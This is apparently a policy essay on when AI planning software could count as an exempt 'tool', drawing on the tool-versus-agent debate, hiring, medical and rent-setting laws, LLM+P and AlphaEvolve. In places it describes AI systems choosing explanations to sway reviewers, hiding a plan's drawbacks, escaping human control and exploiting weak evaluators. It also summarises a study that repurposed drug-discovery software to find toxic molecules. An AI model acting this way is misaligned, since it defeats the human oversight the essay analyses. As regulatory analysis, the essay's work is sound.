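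There is little evidence yet of how well the exclusion works, because many of the Act's main duties have not yet taken effect and the evasions that Meszaros and colleagues describe are thought experiments. The Act mostly regulates products, so its drafters could leave research alone until a system reached the people it might harm, whereas Cohen's ban would apply to development itself. Excluding everything before release would therefore permit the activity he wants to stop.

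## Testing for the absence of real-world actuators

A planner passes the third test if it has no actuators, so its output has no effect in the world until a person decides to act on it. The idea is older than any proposal to restrict planning. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

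Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays the best route it finds and leaves the driving to people. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can choose the tool version wherever the calculation is a separate step, as it is in most or all modern software. He expected even a very capable general AI to be far safer as a tool, because it would have no reason to mislead anyone about its results.

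The shared first step is planning, so an exemption built on Karnofsky's distinction would depend entirely on what happens after the search.

Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool could propose the collection for people to approve, and that programmers could remove particular approval steps once experience had shown they were unnecessary. Under this arrangement, a system could pass the test at first and then lose its human reviewers one step at a time. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the right response was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is roughly what a restriction with an exemption for tools would be.

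### Why tools tend to become agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Much of his reply concerns summarising the plan for the user, a step Karnofsky had treated as easy. The full explanation for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a program predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted.

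Programmers could try to fix this by giving plans a higher score when people understand them. Yudkowsky objected that the program would then choose its explanations for their effect on the reader. For example, if the score depended only on how well things turned out, a false prediction could score highly because it led the reader to do the right thing. This problem doesn't arise for a route planner, which displays its answer through ordinary handwritten code, but it could arise for a language model that both makes and explains plans.

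Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without their owners' approval, and cars adjust the fuel mixture without the driver's. People notice the programs that require their approval and overlook the rest. He thought that sending plans through a human might reduce the risk, but admitted he hadn't made much progress on saying precisely what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion. A legislature that adopted this test would need to work that out.

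The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons, the first of which is economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. Similarly, if a program plans a delivery route in one second and a dispatcher takes a minute to check it, doubling the program's speed saves half a second, while removing the dispatcher saves sixty seconds.

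Gwern adds that the reviewer contributes less as the program improves. In "advanced chess", a person and an engine play as a team. At first, people chose most of the moves and used the engine to look for blunders. Later, they picked from its suggestions. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings.

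His second reason is that acting makes a system better at its task. An agent can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run, while a tool has to work with what people give it. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience to know when to hold back, the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. This argument matters less for narrow-domain planners, many of which would gain little from exploring, such as a route planner that already has an accurate map.

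*Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the same debate, suggests that a planner might recommend that its owner let it act, because the best plan makes the most effective use of everything the owner has, including the planner. A route planner can't propose this because its action space contains only roads. A planner that could propose it would already have failed a strict test for a closed action space.

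Some evidence supports the economic argument. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's original post wrote that people in that job usually start by writing a program that answers a question, then, once its answers are reliable, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that the companies developing language models are trying to make them more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

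An exemption for tools would encourage companies to keep a human reviewer, though perhaps not in the way a legislature intends. A company that would save money by removing the reviewer, but would then need a licence, has a reason to keep one who costs almost nothing and rarely changes the software's plans.

### One program, two results

An inspector applying the test would begin with the planner's outgoing connections, looking for motors and other machinery it controls, accounts it can pay from, and any network address it can send commands to. This is easier than establishing that a simulator is sealed, because incoming data doesn't matter, so a planner that reads live traffic reports could still pass.

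The result depends on the installation more than on the program, however, and the same planner can pass in one place and fail in another:

| Planner | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | It prints a move for a player to consider | It plays the move in an online game |
| Route planner | A driver sees the route on a phone | It steers a self-driving van |
| Delivery optimiser | A dispatcher approves each round | It sends rounds straight to automatic sorting machines |
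| SAT solver | An engineer reads the answer | Another program acts on the answer |
| Superoptimiser | A programmer decides whether to use the code | A compiler inserts the code automatically |
| Molecular design software | A chemist reads the list of candidates | An automated laboratory makes them |

The test is over-inclusive in the last column. Nobody needs protection from an engine that plays its own moves online, or from a compiler that inserts a faster sequence of instructions after proving that it gives the same results. A developer also can't certify at the time of sale that a planner will have no actuators, since a customer may be able to connect one in an afternoon. If the test applied only to the product as sold, a developer could pass it by supplying a planner that displays its plans on a screen, with a well-documented way to export them to other software.

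### People as actuators

A bigger difficulty is that people can take the place of an actuator. When a navigation app tells a driver to turn left, the driver turns the wheel, and this can legally count as a further human decision. But if the driver always follows the directions, replacing the driver with a motor would barely change where the vehicle goes. Gwern describes drivers who follow such directions as "appendages" of the tool. He also points out that people check a tool less as they come to trust it.

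Even careful users may be unable to see the harm a planner does. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, a result in the theory of traffic under which an extra road can make everyone's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two routes:

- The northern route begins with a narrow bridge and ends with a wide road.
- The southern route begins with a wide road and ends with a narrow tunnel.

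The wide roads always take 45 minutes. The bridge and the tunnel each take one minute for every hundred drivers who use them. With 2,000 drivers on each route, every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Then a navigation app starts showing a side street that takes almost no time and leads from the far end of the bridge to the near end of the tunnel. Each driver can now avoid both wide roads. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the bridge takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide road, and the same is true of the tunnel. So everyone uses both the bridge and the tunnel, and every journey takes 80 minutes.

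No driver can do better alone, because switching back to either old route would take 85 minutes. Even a driver who checked the app's suggestion perfectly would correctly conclude that it was the fastest route available. The app has no actuators and the drivers have reviewed its output, yet it has added 15 minutes to each of 4,000 journeys. Individual review protects people from plans that are bad for them individually, but is much less effective against the combined effect of many plans.

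The concern with more capable planners is that people will follow plans they don't understand. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post thought that driving directions were probably fine, but that someone who followed a large and complicated plan without knowing the purpose of its steps could cause something they never intended. The commenter expected most of the benefit of very capable AI to come from plans like that. If so, requiring people to understand a plan before acting on it would give up much of that benefit, but much of the protection would be lost without the requirement.

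### Measuring whether review is real

A legislature could deal with this by defining "a further human decision" as one that could realistically have gone the other way, and by requiring evidence that it could have. Three measurements would help: the share of outputs that people carry out unchanged, the time they spend reviewing each one, and the information they have about the planner's reasons.

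Take two companies whose dispatchers approve a planner's assignments during an eight-hour day. One sends out repair crews and the other delivers parcels.

| | Repair company | Parcel company |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments per dispatcher per day | 400 | 4,800 |
| Assignments the dispatcher overrides | 120 (30%) | 48 (1%) |
| Assignments carried out unchanged | 280 (70%) | 4,752 (99%) |
| Average time available for each | 72 seconds | 6 seconds |
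| What the dispatcher sees | Expected arrival time, the crew's skills, two alternatives | Van number and address |

The repair company's planner looks like a tool, and the parcel company's dispatcher looks like an actuator. The time and the information support that conclusion much better than the override rates do. An override rate depends on how good the planner is as well as on how careful the reviewer is. Let *p* be the share of assignments that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones that the dispatcher catches, and *f* the share of good ones that the dispatcher changes anyway. The override rate is then

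*r* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Very different values of *p*, *d* and *f* can produce the same rate:

| Override rate | Bad assignments | Bad ones caught | Good ones changed | Bad ones carried out, per 1,000 assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 190 |
| 30% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 140 |

If a parcel company's dispatcher changes only 1% of the planning software's assignments, the software may be excellent and the dispatcher careful, or the software may be poor and the dispatcher may approve nearly everything. A repair company's dispatcher who changes 30% may be finding every mistake or changing assignments at random.

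A legislature therefore shouldn't set a minimum override rate. A planner that improved would eventually lose its exemption because dispatchers would have less reason to override it. A company close to the minimum could also have its planner add absurd assignments for dispatchers to reject, or count moving a departure by one minute as an override. It would be better to treat a low rate as a reason for an inspector to look more closely.

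The closer look could consist of planting mistakes, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to the X-rays their security staff examine. An inspector could add twenty bad assignments to a dispatcher's queue, with a safeguard to cancel any that the dispatcher approved. A dispatcher who normally catches 5% of mistakes would probably find about one of them, and the chance of finding ten or more would be well under one in a million. This measures *d* directly, whatever the quality of the planner. The planted mistakes would have to resemble ones the planner might make, since obvious mistakes would test very little.

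Review time is easy to record but also easy to fake. An average of 72 seconds might mean that a dispatcher considers each assignment for about that long, or that the dispatcher leaves assignments waiting and then approves 400 at once. A developer could also disable the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds, which would set a minimum time without ensuring that the dispatcher pays attention. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can assess a round of 140 stops in six seconds.

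Checking whether a reviewer has access to the reasons for a plan takes more judgement, because the inspector has to decide what a competent person would need in order to reject it. For a route, a map and the expected minutes are enough. For a chemical synthesis, a chemist would want to see published examples of each reaction. When a neural network supplies the score, there may be no such explanation, and the reviewer can only compare the plan with what they would have done themselves. Gwern passes on a warning from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may omit an important drawback of a plan or make the plan look as attractive as possible. An inspector would therefore have to compare what the reviewer sees with what the planner computed.

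### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law that depends on human involvement. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for differences in results by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

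The law covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them, this happens when an employer does any of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
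- uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

The law therefore does not cover an employer whose staff make the decision with only modest help from software, just as a restriction on planning would not cover a planner whose output people genuinely review.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices about four months after the law took effect. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

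These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have put the audit where the students couldn't find it, or might have decided that the law didn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Of the 26 firms that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

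The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other kinds of employer may behave differently. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. But the explanation based on the law's scope doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties because they describe their internal procedures differently.

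An employer could meet the wording of the weighting condition while defeating its purpose. Suppose an employer scores applicants out of 100 on three criteria and gives the software's score a weight of 33%, an interview 34% and the CV 33%, so that the software has no more weight than any other criterion. Suppose also that interviewers give everyone between 70 and 75 and nearly all the CVs score about the same, while the software's scores run from 10 to 90. The software can then move an applicant's total by 26.4 points and the interview by only 1.7, so the software decides almost every case. A rule about planners based on how many factors a reviewer considers, or how much weight each has, would have the same weakness.

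Employers also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them. According to Wright and colleagues, the highest penalty for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed discrimination could lead to much more expensive lawsuits. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

The city agency responsible did little to challenge these decisions. New York State's Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper. Three-quarters of the test calls that auditors made to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the agency.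 According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

The agency has since agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which is closer to what an inspector of planning software would have to do. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 client note from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the agency in general, since it has a new commissioner, more staff and a new data analysis division. The earlier record still suggests that a legislature can't leave developers to decide privately whether their human review is good enough.

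### Software that advises doctors

American medical law has an exemption that comes even closer to the test for actuators. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which generally brings it under the supervision of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of that category. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

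1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

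The fourth legal criterion is that the software must let doctors see the reasons for its recommendations. This is stricter than requiring a doctor to click "approve", because software that gives no reasons fails however carefully the doctor thinks. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends and what the software makes possible, so a program can satisfy it even if busy doctors never open the page that explains the recommendation.

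The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software should offer a list of options to qualify, and software that gave one specific recommendation was a device. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. This makes sense medically, because adding inferior treatments to a list doesn't help anyone. But it also removes one of the few features that required doctors to choose, since the easiest thing to do with a single recommendation is accept it.

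Language models make the boundary harder to enforce because their developers don't fix the output in advance. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 instructions based on the criteria for exempt software and then asked them about patients. The models kept to the criteria when the questions were about preventive care. In emergencies, they often gave specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, the kind of advice that would make software a device. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the experiment shows why an inspector should read a system's stated purpose and also test what it does in urgent cases, when a doctor has the least time to review its output.

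### Rent recommendations

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that its software used confidential data from competing landlords and helped them keep rents high. The software arguably had an actuator, even though landlords set the rents. According to the complaint, it could accept its own recommendations automatically within limits that the landlord had set, and RealPage encouraged landlords to use this feature. Employees who wanted to depart from a recommendation had to justify doing so.

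Tenants who sued separately alleged that landlords accepted 80% to 90% of the recommendations. RealPage said the true figure was much lower. The dispute shows a further weakness of override rates, since they depend on what counts as acceptance. If the software recommends $2,000 a month and the landlord charges $1,990, one side can call this a rejection and the other can say the software determined 99.5% of the rent. An inspector should therefore record the size of each change as well as the number of changes.

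The Department of Justice announced a settlement of its case against RealPage in November 2025 and submitted it for court approval. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate current recommendations, to train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It also agreed to change features that had limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

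These terms deal mainly with the information that goes into the software. The government didn't try to make landlords consider each recommendation more carefully, and that probably wouldn't have worked. A landlord who thought hard about a recommendation to charge more might well conclude that it was good advice. The alleged harm came from many landlords following recommendations that suited each of them.

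### A search for poisons that passes the test

In all these cases, the concern is that the human decision might be a formality, but a planner can also be hazardous when a human really does decide. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an example. Some of the researchers worked for an American company that uses software to look for new medicines, and the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company how its technology might be misused. To find out, the researchers reversed the part of the software's score that normally penalises toxic molecules.

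The program ran on one of the company's servers and, in less than six hours, produced about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included some known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic.

The software had no actuators. It produced a list, which could have no effect until a chemist acted on it. It would also score extremely well on the measures of review. The researchers had the expertise to judge the results and made none of the molecules, so an inspector would record that people had overridden all 40,000 suggestions. But someone who meant to build a weapon could review the list just as carefully.

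Urbina and colleagues didn't show that anyone could turn the list into a weapon. The toxicity figures were predictions, some of them probably wrong, and the researchers neither tested the molecules nor worked out how to make them. Making them would take skill, equipment and ingredients, some of which governments control, and a toxic molecule may be too unstable or too hard to handle to be useful. New molecules also arguably add little to the danger, since existing chemical weapons are lethal enough and the difficulty lies in producing them. But an unfamiliar molecule might not appear on any list of controlled substances.

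A test for actuators can't identify which chemists intend harm, and it shouldn't be expected to. Cohen's argument for a restriction concerns agents that escape human control. The molecule search shows no sign of doing so, since it can't act and it stops when someone turns it off. The danger is misuse by a person who stays in control and wants the harmful result. Requiring a human decision protects against loss of control because it gives people a chance to refuse, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because the person who would have to refuse is the one who asked for the plan.

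## When an exempt planner becomes part of a larger system

The molecule search produced only a list because nobody had connected it to a laboratory. In a composite system, one program supplies the planner with a problem and another acts on its answer. If a law exempts such systems part by part, every part can qualify for the exemption even though the whole system takes requests, plans and acts.

### From a request to a robot's movements

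Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, connected GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, to a classical planner, a general-purpose planner like Blackbox. They then tried the combination on a home robot. A user asked it to move a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away an empty soup can from the side table. The system handled the request as follows:

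1. A person had already written a domain file, which lists the robot's possible actions with their preconditions and effects. The file is in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and stays the same for every request.
2. GPT-4 turned the request into a second PDDL file, the problem file. This names the objects and places, gives the distances and the starting situation, and states the goal. GPT-4 had one worked example to imitate.
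3. The planner searched for the cheapest plan. The robot would carry the bottle as far as the side table, put it down, throw away the can, pick the bottle up again and go on to the pantry, at a total cost of 22.
4. The robot carried out the plan. When there is no robot, GPT-4 translates the plan back into English instead.

GPT-4 also planned the task without help. It took the bottle to the pantry first and went back for the can, which cost 31.

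A restriction that exempted components one at a time would have little hold on this robot:

| Part | What it does | Why it might escape the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain file | Lists the robot's actions | It is a text file |
| Language model | Translates the request | It compares no plans |
| Classical planner | Finds the cheapest plan | Its list of actions is fixed and its output is text |
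| Robot's controller | Carries out one action after another | It has motors but does not plan |

Inspecting the whole robot would give a more useful answer. The robot fails the test for actuators, since it carries out its plan by moving things around a house. But its action space is closed, because a person wrote the list of actions and GPT-4 could only fill in objects, facts and goals.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 140 tasks, 20 in each of seven domains such as stacking blocks, mixing cocktails and changing tyres, using an open-source planner called Fast Downward. GPT-4 alone, given one worked example, found a correct plan for 24 tasks, and adding the planner raised that to 97. Most of the remaining failures came from GPT-4's translation. In a domain about painting floor tiles, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, and the system solved none of the 20 tasks. Without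 the worked example, the system solved none of the 140 tasks.

### When the model writes the actions too

Later systems differ in how much of the formal problem they leave to the language model.

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) compared six language models that had to translate only the goals, which video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came from ambiguous wording and from limits on what the domain file could express.

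Other systems have the model write the actions as well. *PDDLCoder* (2026) presents one with a success rate of 89.6%, compared with 45.3% for the earlier NL2Plan. One of the systems in the comparison failed to produce valid PDDL for 34 problems, most often because its actions referred to kinds of fact that did not exist or had badly defined names. In another, the model revised its own work without an outside program to check it, and 49% of the problems it wrote contained syntax errors.

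A syntax error stops the planner, but an action defined with the wrong effects doesn't. An inspector can't review the actions in advance because the list doesn't exist until a user makes a request. The whole system therefore has an open action space, even though the planner inside it receives a fixed list each time it runs.

*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) argues that earlier tests overestimated language models that translate descriptions into formal planning problems, because the test problems were small and their descriptions matched the formal version almost item by item. A request to deliver a parcel to each of 500 houses is one sentence, but the formal problem has at least 500 goals. Standard methods did worse when short descriptions expanded into large formal problems. The paper proposes that the model instead write a small program that generates the formal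 problem. The model writes a new program for each problem, so an inspector cannot approve a single program in advance, as they could with a delivery company's encoding program.

Automatic checks catch only some of the errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a planner confirms that the model's specification can be executed, but an executable specification can still differ from what the user wanted. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) looks for such differences in how GPT-5 and two other models formulate optimisation problems, scoring the variables, constraints and objective function separately.

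In the example of the depot that had to send out 23 pallets, suppose a language model defines the vans and their costs correctly but leaves out the requirement to carry all the pallets. The solver will correctly find that the cheapest plan is to send no vans, at zero cost. A dispatcher would notice that mistake at once, but might not notice a missing limit on one driver's hours.

### A general model inside a narrow search

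Developers can also reverse the arrangement, so that a search program runs the process and calls on a general model for ideas. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system for improving computer programs, works this way. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
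2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to the code. A fast version of Gemini supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator scores the new program.
5. The database stores the result, and the loop starts again with the promising versions.

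AlphaEvolve is therefore a planner, with the evaluator as its objective function and changes to the code as its actions. Novikov and colleagues call it a superoptimisation agent. It resembles STOKE, except that a language model suggests the changes, whereas STOKE makes them at random.

One of its first uses was in Google's data centres, where a program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while it still has idle processors, or the reverse, and the spare capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve searched for a function that scores each machine for a given job, and tested its candidates in a simulator with records of past workloads. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The function it found is

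score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, and three machines could take it:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 8 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| C | 20 | 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

By this score the job goes to machine C. Machine B comes last because the job would take half of its memory but only a tenth of its processors, and the 18 processors left over would have to share 4 gigabytes.

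Google tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used and then installed it in all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind reported in its announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the function had been in use for more than a year.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication that Google uses to train Gemini. The operation became 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures all come from Google, but they are modest and specific, and the company checked the data-centre figure against measurements after installation.

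### Whether the result is still a scheduler or a compiler

Borg is still a scheduler with the new function. The function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so it can't give Borg any new actions. It is also short enough for anyone to read. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can understand it and predict what it will do.

AlphaEvolve is harder to exempt because its actions are changes to program code, which makes its action space about as broad as that of a planner that can run any script. The user marks which parts of the code it can change, but this doesn't limit what the new code does when the evaluator runs it.

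The same division appears in compilers. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the part of LLVM, a widely used compiler, that decides when to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. After a day and a half, the search had found a rule that made one of Google's programs 5.23% smaller than LLVM's existing rule did. A version of the new rule is 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for the old one. LLVM checks separately whether each replacement is legal, so a bad rule might make a program larger or slower but could not make it give wrong results.

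The finished compiler should keep whatever exemption it had, because it contains no language model and does no searching that it didn't do before. But an exemption for compilers shouldn't extend to the search that produced the rule, because the same search does a different job when given a different evaluator.

Google's descriptions of AlphaEvolve would support either side in a dispute about this. Google Cloud's product documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, calls it a "specialized AI coding agent", while Google DeepMind's review of its first year, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), calls it a "versatile, general-purpose system". The review reports uses in DNA sequencing, electricity grids and advertising, and says the logistics company FM Logistic improved its route efficiency by 10.4%. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius,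 2026) offers the same product for designing microchips, planning delivery networks and training large AI models. A company that used AlphaEvolve only for delivery routes could truthfully say it had bought a route optimiser.

The saving in Gemini's training time is also relevant to whether the planner can gain abilities through its own actions. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with better language models, and here it sped up the training of the model it depends on. The saving was only 1%, and Google still had to put the change into production. But an inspector who looked only at a single run would see a program that divides up matrices and would miss the effect on later versions of AlphaEvolve.

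### Connecting a search to equipment

Some of AlphaEvolve's searches already depend on physical equipment. To improve Gemini's matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve timed candidate programs on real AI chips. These trials were nearly harmless, since a bad candidate only wasted a little time on a chip.

Chemistry and biology would be different. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that require manual experiments, because it needs an automatic score for every candidate. An automated laboratory would remove that limit. Software would send a recipe to machines that mix, heat and measure, and the machines would return the measurement as the score.

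This is more practical than it used to be because newer systems need fewer candidates. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of suggestions from its language model, whereas AlphaEvolve can work with thousands. A laboratory that tested 100 samples a day would take 27 years to test a million suggestions, but only a month to test 3,000.

Suppose a company connects a program that chooses molecules, a program that plans how to make them, and a laboratory robot. The first program outputs a list, the second outputs recipes, and the robot follows recipes without comparing plans. As with LLM+P, each part arguably falls outside the restriction. But no chemist now reviews the programs' output before the robot makes the molecule, and that review was the reason for treating both programs as tools.

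The evaluator also becomes a safety concern. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, warns that AlphaEvolve's search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. In a laboratory, an evaluator that measured only a reaction's yield might give a high score to a recipe that released a dangerous amount of heat. Writing a good evaluator is slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead it to valid solutions, and they could do this by trial and error because their failures were only bad programs.

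Not every such laboratory is dangerous. A robot that mixes twenty harmless ingredients to find a better paint has actuators, but its closed action space contains little that could hurt anyone. A laboratory's action space depends largely on the chemicals it stocks, which an inspector can check more easily than the software.

### Regulating the model and exempting the solver

People who write solvers could object that the danger comes from the general model. Fast Downward cannot interpret a request in English, and AlphaEvolve's loop has no new programs to test unless Gemini proposes them. If the law already licensed capable language models, it would cover every composite system that contained one, and a legislature could leave solvers unregulated. Licensing models would also be much easier to enforce than restricting solvers, because few companies train the most capable models, while anyone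 can download a solver.

There is some evidence that solvers matter less as models improve. In the *PDDLCoder* comparison, letting the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash plan directly worked better than every system that used a classical planner except PDDLCoder. The ranking differed with some other models. But one direct-planning method succeeded on 74.5% of problems overall and still produced no working plans involving more than 100 objects, because it left out necessary actions or declined to plan. PDDLCoder produced a working plan for the largest problem in the same set.

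*Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) found a similar limit in numerical problems. Language models became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, and persistent errors made them poorly suited to optimising on their own. A solver therefore still adds the scale and accuracy that a plan with thousands of steps would need.

A regulator who tests a language model alone could underestimate what it can do with a free solver attached. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding a planner roughly quadrupled GPT-4's score without any change to the model. If a licence depends on capability, the regulator should test the model with the best solvers available. Adding a solver does not change the amount of computation used in training, so it would not affect a licence based on that measure.

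Openly available models weaken the argument further. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems that appeared after AlphaEvolve and use language models for similar searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The paper also tests models whose weights anyone can download. A licensing law can stop a company from releasing a model, but once people have copies, the law can't easily stop them from connecting one to a solver.

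Osogami proposes counting the actions an agent takes on its own. This avoids the argument over components, because the count is the same whichever component chose the actions. He notes that a language model or an outside program, such as a general-purpose planner, can direct an agent's actions. Under the simplest version of his rule, a regulator could allow sequences of *T* actions once there was good reason to believe that sequences of *T* − 1 actions had very low risk.

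On this measure, the home robot's tidying plan has eight steps, whether GPT-4 or the classical planner produced it. But a developer could reduce the count to one by defining "tidy the house" as a single action. Osogami also assumes that people can identify and remove harmful individual actions during development, which they can't do if a language model writes the actions later.

### Who answers for the assembled system

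A legislature that wants to keep solvers available but control what people build with them has several options. They differ most in their effect on open-source projects.

| Rule | What it would mean for a free solver's maintainers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the component but judge the assembled system | No duties | Finding the system and deciding where it ends |
| Make the integrator responsible | No legal duties, but requests for documentation | Several parties may share the integration |
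| Exempt only fixed products | A licence, or an end to distribution | Harmless libraries lose their exemption |

Under the rule that applies to assembled systems, anyone could still download Fast Downward. A puzzle game that used it would be exempt, but a laboratory robot that did would need an inspection. The rule directs inspections to the systems that could cause harm, but inspectors have to know that a system exists. Liu and colleagues published the code for LLM+P, so a competent programmer could assemble something similar without telling anyone.

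Inspectors also have to decide which programs belong to the system. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a group of AI agents can serve as one member of a larger group, which can itself be a member of a still larger one. A workable boundary would include every program an output passes through before a person makes a real decision about it. The home robot would then count as one system, from the request to the motors. AlphaEvolve would not count as part of Borg, because Google tested the new function and chose to install it.

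A rule could hold the integrator (whoever connects the parts) responsible, as European financial law does with trading firms that use someone else's algorithm. This would give inspectors someone to question and spare volunteers who have no control over what others build.

AlphaEvolve shows how the duty could be divided between a provider and its customer. Google made it generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. The customer provides a starting program and goals and receives improved, human-readable code. Google runs the model and the search, while the customer chooses what to measure and what the finished code will control. It would be reasonable to hold Google responsible for containing the search and the customer responsible for the evaluator and the use of the result. A statute would have to assign these responsibilities explicitly, because otherwise each party could plausibly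 describe the other as the integrator.

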